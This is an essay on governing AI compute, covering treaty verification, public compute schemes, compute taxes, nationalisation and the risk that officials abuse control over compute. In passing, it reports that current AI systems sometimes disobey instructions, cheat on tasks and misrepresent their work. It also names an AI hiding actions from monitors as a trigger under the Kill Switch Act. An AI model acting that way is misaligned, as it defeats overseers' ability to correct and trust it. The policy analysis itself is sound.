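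The hardest part of such an agreement is checking what a computation is for without seeing a company's models or a state's secrets. An inspector can learn almost nothing about what a computer is calculating by standing next to it. One solution uses a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips. A separate, secured computer repeats some of the declared work and compares the results with the copied data, and the inspector learns only whether they match. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which both sides have to trust the same analogue parts, which both can inspect, but do not have to trust any of the same digital parts.

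Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification. If fully developed, each could provide evidence on all four checks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | A state may not trust a foreign chip, and may have to replace insecure ones |
| Network taps | A device compares data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
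| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and trusted chips repeat some of the work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

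Using several layers of verification makes cheating riskier. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But the three layers that rely on people could fail together, because a government that tightly controlled its scientists could intimidate potential whistleblowers and coach the staff whom inspectors interviewed.

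Those three layers are also the ones states could use soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the other three until engineers have made substantial progress. They limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of chips for months, but Plan S would have to detect much smaller violations.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) is the most recent review, written by an interested non-expert. It concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the technical verification tools aren't ready and countries would have to rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. The AI Futures Project similarly expects that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its GPUs for a time. An unprepared pause would therefore take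 AI away from hospitals and businesses as well as researchers, which makes governments less likely to agree to one.

Much of the current engineering aims to prove that chips are running only permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that such proof could support a pause on all training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, Lui adds, but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting all or most of the effort into the easier task. Plan A, for example, would need both kinds of verification within a few years.

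Even the easier task is unfinished. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, at least one of which would have to work for its author to be confident of slowing training substantially:

- make the chips prove that known work fills more than 95% of their computation or memory;
- wipe their memory every few minutes, which would erase a half-trained model;
- repeat enough of their work to keep the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%.

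The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these levels. The first level would slow a cheat down but could not enforce Plan S. At a company with as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the remaining 5% could perform 10^24 operations in about eight hours.

Cryptography might eventually offer a better way to verify training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that existing rules on training compute rely on companies' own reports because no technical method of verifying training exists. They cite recent assessments that zero-knowledge proofs are promising but still impractical for the largest models.

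IFP's proposed AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) is meant to speed up this work. Besides the verifiable data centre, it would provide hardware on which governments, companies and non-profits could test their tools, and run prize competitions funded by philanthropists. Two American research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would fund longer-term projects. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's permission, which would be useful even if China never signed an agreement. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now can affect which agreements are politically possible later.

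### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't explain what these would be. China said in its account that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

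The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither government announced a limit on chips, training or automated research.

The summits show that leaders now discuss AI and China together. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would ever connect the two in the way Plan A requires, because politicians see them as separate issues. Leaders are still a long way from letting each other's inspectors into data centres, so an incident channel would be a more realistic first test. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later.

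### Hidden data centres and the rewards of cheating

A treaty might restrain only the countries that kept to it. China or the United States could hide a data centre, and each would suspect the other. Based on the power figures for OpenAI's fleet, a secret site with 100,000 H100s would use about 110 megawatts, as much as 86,000 American homes. That is hard to conceal, but many factories use as much electricity, and a state could split the chips between several sites. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips smugglers have brought into China spans a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so today's information couldn't rule out a secret site with 100,000.

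How much a cheater would gain depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Under Plan A, the open projects would keep improving with far more compute, so a secret project with 100,000 chips would probably fall behind, but under Plan S's long halt, the same project might lead the world. Plan S therefore needs better detection than Plan A, even though its rules are simpler.

Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. They considered a stricter plan that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to react. They rejected this plan so that people could keep using safe AI. Their proposal relies instead on strong verification and enforcement.

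Countries that race without an agreement also have hidden projects, so rejecting a treaty doesn't remove the uncertainty. A treaty could still reduce the danger if most large violations were detected and the countries that obeyed it kept enough compute and expertise to respond when another country cheated.

### Incentives to strike first

Threats against data centres could start the conflict they are supposed to prevent. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres invite seizure, sabotage or destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike and hit back. Because a data centre can't survive a first strike, its owner might feel pressure to use it before losing it.

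Friedman's comparison is incomplete because destroying a rival's data centres doesn't destroy the missiles or cyberweapons it can retaliate with, so striking first would not save the attacker's own data centres. This makes a surprise attack less attractive between countries that both depend on their declared compute, though a country with little compute would lose less than one with a lot. But a country with a secret reserve would gain from a strike that destroyed everyone's known chips. This kind of deterrence therefore depends, as a treaty does, on being able to find hidden chips.

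False alarms remain a problem under both MAIM and Plan A. An ordinary change in how a company used its chips might look like the start of a secret project, and there might be little time to ask about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes the monitoring and the mutual destruction in detail but has almost no procedures for making decisions. Without such procedures, the two governments could agree on what the monitoring showed but disagree about whether it justified an attack.

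### Countries with little compute

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China, the two most powerful countries in AI, would write most of the rules. They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would set policy by consensus, approve inspections and appoint the head of the technical body. Either member could veto that body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would have no vote on the council unless it admitted them. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions.

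Friedman makes the same complaint about Plan A, which treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations for other countries' data centres, with little regard for their sovereignty. A government that let a foreign power build a deliberately vulnerable target on its territory would put its own people at risk. The plan's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" also assumes such governments would have few objections.

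Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can adapt quickly, and that anyone who built superintelligence would endanger people everywhere. They would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They model their plan on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. That treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas Plan S would hold the United States and China to the same limits as everyone else. Even so, a country that saw the rules as a way of keeping it behind might refuse to join, or leave, and develop the restricted AI itself. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the nuclear treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same.

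Scher and colleagues would allow the council to admit states with particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, which has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, would have a strong claim, and so would Taiwan if China accepted its participation. Most countries have no such leverage, but they would still have to follow the limits and depend on the council to decide when to end them.

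## Public access, shared ownership and state takeover

A country with no vote on the rules might still get some compute, or some of the income from it. People who want to spread compute more widely may be asking for any of four things: access to it, a share of its income, a vote on its use, or ownership of the chips or the company. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Anthropic's customers use its compute without sharing in its income, and Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic but have no votes.

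### Public compute programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to chips, models and data from public bodies, universities and companies. Its pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, counts more than 25 private partners. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 17 hours in the first half of 2026, though the award pays for coordination, training and support rather than chips.

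One source of chips will be Horizon, a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). It has 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), and opened to early users in November. UT Austin (2025), which runs the centre, says its total of just over 5,000 GPUs gives it the most AI computing power in academia.

California's programme, CalCompute, has no chips yet. SB 53 called for a plan for a public computing resource, but the state left the project out of its budget in May 2026. An independent group then organised the planning consortium itself (StateScoop, *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*, 2026). The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the California Legislature wants it to cover costs, possible funding and governance. The consortium's director, Daniel Romo, wants communities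 to have "some kind of sense of control" over frontier companies, which is closer to asking for a say in their decisions than for access to compute.

The United Kingdom is further along. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with £250 million and two supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The technology department, DSIT (2026), has promised over £1 billion to expand the programme at least twentyfold by 2030.

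The European Union's plans are much larger. It already funds 19 "AI factories" attached to supercomputers, and in July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes a budget of about €10 billion in public money and €20 billion in private investment. But the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, and the first bids were not due until 3 December.

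The EU and several member states will buy computing time from the consortia that build and run the AI gigafactories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). That gives the public access and perhaps some bargaining power as a large customer, but it doesn't automatically give governments control, and most of the investment stays private. The chips will still come from American companies. Electricity in the EU can also cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited in McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

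### What access can and cannot change

The table compares these programmes with OpenAI's estimated 1,743,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Each GH200 counts as one H100 and each Blackwell chip as 2.3. The gigafactories are assumed to use chips like Blackwell.

| System | Chips | H100-equivalents | Size of OpenAI's fleet relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | About 5,400 | 320 times |
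| Horizon | 4,000 | About 9,200 | 190 times |
| All seven EU gigafactories, if built | 600,000 | About 1,380,000 | 1.3 times |

Isambard-AI would need about 53 days to perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold, and no one else could use it during that time. If OpenAI's compute could sustain 20 million AI researchers, as one estimate suggests, a machine 320 times smaller could sustain about 60,000, or about 150 for each of the 414 university projects that have used AIRR. That could transform a university department if it also had a good enough model, but it would not let the public keep up with a frontier company.

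Only the EU's plan approaches frontier scale, and by the time the gigafactories open, the companies will have many more chips. Seven consortia would also divide the compute among many users. A government that wanted a frontier model would have to reserve most of the compute for one project, which would conflict with the aim of broad access.

Public compute is more useful for checking the companies' work than for competing with it. California's Government Operations Agency recommends a publicly owned CalCompute that independent researchers could use to test advanced systems and evaluate safety measures. Researchers can study open models on public chips, but to study closed ones they would also need the company's cooperation or a law requiring it.

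The agency would fund CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verifiers. Renting the equivalent of Isambard-AI for a year would cost about $95 million at $2 per H100-hour. A 10% surcharge would cover that only if developers spent $950 million a year on verification. For comparison, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, and 10% of that is $40,000. The surcharge might pay for a small testing facility, but California would need another source of money for anything larger.

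Critics of public compute worry about waste as well as scale. Chips age quickly. In a year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. But *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports an estimate that Britain's spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1. About two fifths of AIRR's users also said that it had led to new innovations, products or services. The government commissioned both studies, and users have a reason to praise a free service, so neither result settles whether the money would have done more elsewhere.

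Forecasts of demand can be even less reliable. Salmon cites another commissioned report that puts British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. That would keep about 4 million H100s running all year, more than twice OpenAI's fleet. According to the report, national facilities meet about 15% of demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply fewer than 50 million. A government that bought chips to match this forecast could waste a lot of money.

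### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that everyone might one day receive a slice of the compute that runs an advanced model. People could use their slice, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. He called this "universal basic compute", by analogy with universal basic income.

At today's scale, each slice would be tiny. If OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 had been divided among 8.2 billion people, each person would have had about 18 seconds of one H100 a day. At $2 per H100-hour, that is worth a cent a day, or less than $4 a year. The slices would grow with the stock of chips, but if compute became cheaper, their value would grow more slowly.

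The right to sell creates a bigger problem. Most people have no use for raw computing time, so they would probably sell it, and the most likely buyers are companies that want more compute for research. The scheme would then provide an income but leave the same companies in charge of the chips. Banning sales would prevent this but would leave a lot of compute idle.

Donation is the most interesting part of the idea because it would give people a small say in how compute is used. A million people who pooled their slices would control about 210 H100s, enough for a modest research project, though somebody would have to choose and run it. The donors would still have no say over which models the company trained or how it automated its research, unless those decisions also depended on donated compute.

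### Who would pay a compute tax

A tax on compute would raise money while leaving companies to decide how to use their chips. Suppose the United States charged 10% of the rental value of every AI chip in the country. At the end of 2025, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 10% of the world's AI compute, so the American share of 72% would have been about 14 million. At $2 an hour each, around the clock, their rental value would be about $245 billion a year, and the tax would raise about $24.5 billion.

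Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would hand over most of that, since they own most of the chips, and would try to recover it from the companies that rent from them. If Anthropic had borne the full 10% on its compute bill for the first half of 2026, it would have paid about $890 million, or 5.6% of its revenue. It could raise its prices by that much, accept lower profits or use less compute. The cost would therefore fall partly on shareholders and partly on the businesses and people who buy AI services, including services unrelated to frontier research, such as video recommendation.

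If the government divided the money equally among 340 million residents, each would receive about $72 a year. People who used little AI would gain, and heavy users would probably lose. The payment would be a small income, especially for anyone who had lost their job to AI.

The same money would go much further in research. As Gan notes, Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies the estimates of how far AI research could speed itself up, asks in a 2025 paper whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. At the same rental price, $24.5 billion would pay for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. Safety researchers might not be able to spend that much well, and if chip supply couldn't grow, they would be bidding against the companies that paid the tax. Even a 1% tax would pay for about 140,000 H100-equivalents, about 25 times as many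 as Isambard-AI has.

A tax at this level would do little to slow capability research. If companies kept their spending constant, a 10% tax would reduce the compute they could afford by about 9%. Gan assumes that the pace of progress varies with the square root of research compute, so progress would slow by about 5%. A much higher tax would slow progress more, but it would also encourage companies to build data centres abroad. An international agreement on the rate would reduce that problem. Safety researchers and universities would also pay the tax unless the law exempted them, and an exemption would give companies another reason to relabel their work.

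### Public stakes in AI companies

A government could instead own part of a company and collect dividends or sell its shares at a profit. The public would receive more if the company did well and less if it did badly, whereas a tax on chips is due even when a company makes a loss. The government would have to buy the shares, receive them in return for subsidies or permits, or require companies to issue them. If it bought them at a fair price, taxpayers would bear the risk. If it required companies to issue them for free, existing shareholders would get a smaller share of future profits, and investors might put less money into later companies.

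Two American deals from 2025 show that income and control can be separated. The government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Its "golden share" in the steelmaker US Steel lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad, but gives the government no share of the profits.

An ordinary stake in Anthropic would resemble the Intel deal. Even if the government bought a tenth of the shares, the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, would still decide most matters. To influence how the company used its compute, the government would need something like a golden share that let it veto decisions such as using a new model for capability research. It couldn't use that veto to make the company start a safety project.

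The United Kingdom takes small stakes in start-ups and offers them access to compute. Its Sovereign AI fund has £500 million to invest and offers successful start-ups up to 1 million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. In November 2026 it invested in Fractile, a British company that designs AI chips, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). These investments could give the public a share in new companies' profits, but they provide no influence over the foreign companies that have most of the compute.

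The main objection to a large public stake in a frontier company is that it would give the government a financial reason to want fast growth. Officials deciding whether to delay a model would know that a delay could reduce the value of the public's shares. An independent fund could hold the stake to separate it from regulation, but ministers would still know how much money was involved.

### Reserving compute for safety, medicine or defence

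Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support particular uses of compute that serve the public interest, such as safety research and treatments for neglected diseases, with compute allocations, tax incentives, prizes or promises to buy the results. Governments could require companies to set aside a share of their own chips for such work, or give outside researchers public compute.

A small share of a frontier company's compute would exceed what most public programmes provide. One per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times Isambard-AI. But if a company pledges a share of its compute, the wording of the pledge can matter more than the percentage. Gan recalls that in 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. If a company's compute triples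 every year, 20% of the original stock is less than 1% of the total after three years. Within a year of the pledge, OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to use the compute.

A more obvious drawback of reserving part of a small public system is that other researchers will have to wait longer or do without. One award of 1 million GPU-hours from the Sovereign AI fund would occupy all of Isambard-AI for almost eight days. Salmon reports that the machine had enough capacity for its first users, but that demand is now beginning to strain it, particularly because of these awards. Laboratory work and clinical trials may also hold up medical research, in which case money for experiments would help more than extra chips.

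The American government already has strong powers to direct production under the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The president can require companies to accept national defence orders and fulfil them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, but can use this power to control the general civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. The act defines "national defence" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The government used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic to get ventilators and vaccine supplies.

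The government could use a priority order to require a cloud company to provide 100,000 GPUs for a defence project. If the company had no spare chips, it would have to take them from its other customers, who might include OpenAI or Anthropic. The government would pay for the compute, and the act would protect the company from having to pay damages for contracts it broke to comply.

Other parts of the act could be useful. The government can demand information from industry, a power President Biden used to require reports on large training runs. It can make loans and purchase commitments to expand production. It can also approve voluntary agreements between competitors and give the companies a defence against competition law, which might help them coordinate safety measures.

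The act would fit a military project easily and a medical emergency reasonably well. For ordinary safety research, the government would have to argue that the work was necessary for national defence. Courts haven't decided whether the government could use the act to make a company train a new model or hand over an existing one, and trying either would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically. Because "national defence" is a broad purpose, the government could just as well use the act to give capability research more compute.

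### Taking over the companies

The Defense Production Act doesn't let a president take ownership of an AI company. The original version allowed the government to requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during a labour dispute. A takeover today would probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners.

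Supporters of nationalisation argue that no private company should control something as powerful as superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would be running its own project by 2027 or 2028, partly because start-ups couldn't protect their models from foreign spies. The same year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. Supporters can also argue that voters can remove a government but not the founders of Anthropic, and that a single national project would end the race between American companies. A state could also wait, because it doesn't depend on revenue from the next model.

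Building a project from scratch would be very expensive. Chan and colleagues note that frontier companies are already investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan and Apollo programmes combined. Taking over existing companies is therefore more attractive, but the government might not get the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. It would need to take over or renegotiate the rental contracts, or use priority orders to keep the compute. It would also inherit Anthropic's commitments to spend more than half a trillion dollars on compute and infrastructure.

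A merged project could speed up capability research even if the government meant to be cautious. The five largest frontier developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. If the merged project used only 20% of that for capability research, it would still have slightly more compute for that research than OpenAI would if OpenAI used 66% of its own. To slow down, the government would therefore have to choose to use the chips for something else, and it might not do so if it feared losing to China.

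### Whether a state still needs the researchers

An old objection to nationalising a research laboratory is that its scientists, who are its most valuable asset, could resign. The government would then own buildings and equipment that few people knew how to use.

Automated research weakens this objection, because the government would acquire much of the workforce along with the model and the chips. Suppose nine tenths of the researchers resign after a takeover. Work that needs people then takes ten times as long, while AI does the rest at the same speed. The table shows the result if the tasks must be done one after another.

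| Share of project time that AI handles alone | Project time after nine tenths of staff leave |
|---|---|
| None | 10 times as long |
| 26% | 7.7 times as long |
| 90% | 1.9 times as long |
| 99% | 1.1 times as long |

The second row uses Anthropic's August 2026 figure for the share of work that AI completed with only high-level supervision. The match is rough because the figure measures work rather than time, but it suggests that mass resignations would still do great damage today. The objection could become much weaker within a few years if OpenAI builds its automated researcher on schedule.

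Staff who resigned would have less bargaining power too. They could join a competitor or start a company, taking their knowledge with them, but they would need chips to run a comparable automated workforce, and the government might control the supply. But the few people who understood how to supervise the AI systems would become harder to replace. If the government drove them away, it could be left with a fast-moving project that nobody was competent to check.

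Concentration of power is also now a more important objection than losing the staff. In a 2024 essay, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought tentatively concluded that a single Western project would be a bad idea, mainly for this reason. At present, a reckless company has competitors and a government that can investigate it. A single state project would remove the competitors and leave the government to investigate itself. It might also make fewer discoveries, because one management would choose the research directions that several now choose separately. People who want AI to advance more slowly might see that as an advantage.

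Several governments could own a project jointly, as European states do with CERN, the particle physics laboratory. No government could direct the compute alone, and smaller countries would have a vote. But the owners would have to agree on how fast to go and who could use the results, and they would need the United States to contribute most of the chips. A less drastic option is to leave the companies in private hands but require government approval for their largest decisions about compute. Compute would still have several owners, but they would all need permission from the same officials.

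## Abuse of power by those who govern compute

Officials who can direct compute could use that power to help a favoured company, spy on users or keep authority they no longer need. This objection applies to every option, from audits to state takeover, because each gives somebody new information about AI companies or new power over them. Chan and colleagues, who want more oversight, warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research "at all but a favored company".

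### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The American government has already shown how fast it can act against a single company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

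The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models shared. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which also competes with Anthropic.

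Some of the evidence suggests favouritism. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. But an honest official who had seen alarming evidence about only one model might have sent the same letter. The government hadn't set a standard against which anyone could test the decision. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted at the time that the government also hadn't published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. By the end of June, officials were choosing which "trusted partners" could have the models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

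### Slowing every company but one

A government that controls compute could favour a company less visibly, by taking longer to approve a rival's training run or by repeatedly finding reasons to extend an audit. Suppose an order stops a company's AI researchers for six months while software elsewhere doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. By the end, its competitors' software is about 2.5 times as efficient as when the order began, and the company may be far behind even if a court later rules in its favour.

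In return, the favoured company could give officials early access to its best model, which they might use against political opponents. Ordinary favouritism can make a company rich, but this kind could also help the officials stay in power.

### Surveillance of lawful computing

Auditors have to see some of what a company's chips are doing. If they could read customers' conversations with a chatbot, a government that controlled the auditors could find out what journalists were investigating or what its opponents were planning. Identity checks by cloud companies would give the government the customers' names. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial or strategic information among the main risks of governing compute.

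Auditors can make most measurements without access to conversations. For example, they can use chip-hours and token counts to work out how much compute goes to customers. The content of conversations matters when a company might be disguising research as customer traffic, for example by having another firm generate training data with its model. Auditors could examine only the largest accounts, which would leave almost all ordinary users alone but miss research divided among many small accounts. The AI Futures Project adds that network taps could expose users' data if inspectors installed them carelessly, though technical measures might reduce that risk.

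As software improved, dangerous work would need fewer chips, and governments would want to watch more people. MIRI's draft treaty already includes interviews with people who have the skills to do banned research. A government could use such interviews to find out which researchers criticised it.

### Rules that suit the incumbents

A regulator can also end up serving the companies it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because the companies know more than the regulator, can offer its staff higher pay and talk to it every day. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, an amount Anthropic spent on compute about every 41 hours in the first half of 2026. IFP also wants the centre to place staff inside frontier companies and consult those companies on guidelines for automated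 research. The centre needs their knowledge, but each company has a reason to recommend rules that it already meets and a new competitor can't afford to meet.

A national law that overrides state laws would leave the companies with fewer regulators to persuade. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, as originally written, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A Senate draft would let the federal government block models and would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If companies captured the federal regulator under such a law, states would have little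 room to compensate with rules of their own.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

American presidents have kept a national emergency over Iran in force since 1979. Renewing it takes little more than a notice, while a president who ends it risks being blamed for whatever happens next. Officials deciding whether to lift a limit on compute would have the same incentive to keep it. People would blame them for an accident after they lifted it, but would rarely notice if keeping the limit had delayed a medical discovery.

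Governments can also use old emergency declarations for new purposes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government could have based its order against Anthropic on the emergency President Trump declared in 2019 over foreign threats to American communications technology. The essay finds this an even weaker basis than export law, partly because that emergency was about imports.

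### An equal percentage cap

The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on capability research is harder to misuse than a rating of each company's risk, because the same percentage applies to every frontier company and a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. Compute records could also expose an official who took a bribe to ignore a breach, whereas nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

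The bribery argument is stronger than the punishment argument. The same percentage affects companies differently, depending on how they use their chips now.

| Share of compute used for capability research before the cap | Research compute lost under a 50% cap | Research compute lost under a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29% | 71% |
| 50% | None | 60% |
| 30% | None | 33% |

A government that wanted to hurt the first company could set a 50% cap without affecting the other two. Real companies may differ enough for this to work. Anthropic appears to put a larger share of its compute into research than OpenAI, whose share is about half, so a 50% cap might well slow Anthropic and barely affect OpenAI.

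Equal percentage caps also favour large companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. If SpaceXAI had put 80% of its compute into capability research and OpenAI 50%, OpenAI would have had only 1.8 times as much research compute. A 20% cap on both would bring the ratio back to 2.8, because the smaller company could no longer compensate by devoting a larger share to research. A limit on the amount of compute instead of the share would help the smaller company.

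The result also depends on which chips the regulator counts. Suppose an AI laboratory uses 1 million of its 1.5 million chips for capability research, and its parent company has 5 million chips in total. The research uses 20% of the parent's chips, so a 20% cap changes nothing if the regulator counts all of them. If the regulator counts only the laboratory's own chips, the share is 67%, and the laboratory has to cut its research compute by 70% to meet the cap. Google and Meta could benefit from a rule that counts the parent's chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company whose chips they could count.

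Every cap also needs a rule about whom it covers. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, would apply one percentage to all developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The spending threshold exempts small companies, but a legislature could also exempt a company it favours by setting such a threshold just above that company's budget.

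Auditors would have some discretion too. If their measurements can be off by about six percentage points, as Dean and Larsen's estimate suggests, a company that actually uses 17% of its compute for capability research could appear to use anything from 11% to 23%. Under a 20% cap, an auditor could pass or fail that company depending on whether the auditor was friendly or hostile to it. A captured regulator could also let doubtful projects count as safety research.

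Even so, abusing a cap is harder than abusing a secret order. A legislature has to choose the percentage, the definition and the threshold in advance, and anyone with estimates of the companies' compute can work out who would gain. The legislature would also struggle to punish one company without affecting others that use their compute in a similar way.

### A discretionary risk rating

Under a ceiling on risk, a hostile government could target a particular company without changing the rule. It could appoint assessors who were likely to distrust the company, or demand more evidence from it than from its competitors. A captured regulator could accept weak evidence from a company it favoured. Because nobody knows how to measure the risk accurately, both could defend their decisions as honest judgements.

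The AI Futures Project would reduce this danger by averaging the estimates of several assessors and giving each assessor the same weight for every company. But an average doesn't protect a company from one extreme estimate. Suppose three assessors put its monthly risk at 0.5%, 0.8% and 5%. The average is 2.1%, more than twice a 1% ceiling, but the median is 0.8%. The median would prevent one biased assessor from deciding the result, but not two. It could also keep the result low when only one assessor had noticed a real danger.

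### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that the order against Anthropic proves the act is needed, because the government had to improvise with a trade law and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He argues that procedures should be in place before an emergency.

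The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make companies keep the ability to stop a model, cut off users or shut the model down completely. It covers systems that used more than $100 million of compute in development at cloud prices, which is about 7 × 10^25 operations at $2 per H100-hour. To be covered, a system must also be offered to others and have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

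Under the bill, the homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The order could shut a system down, but it would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as limiting the compute a system may use.

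Some covered incidents are hard to invent, such as unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. But the covered incidents also include an AI system hiding an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, which are much easier to find. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A hostile secretary could therefore probably find a qualifying incident at any frontier company and choose which company to punish.

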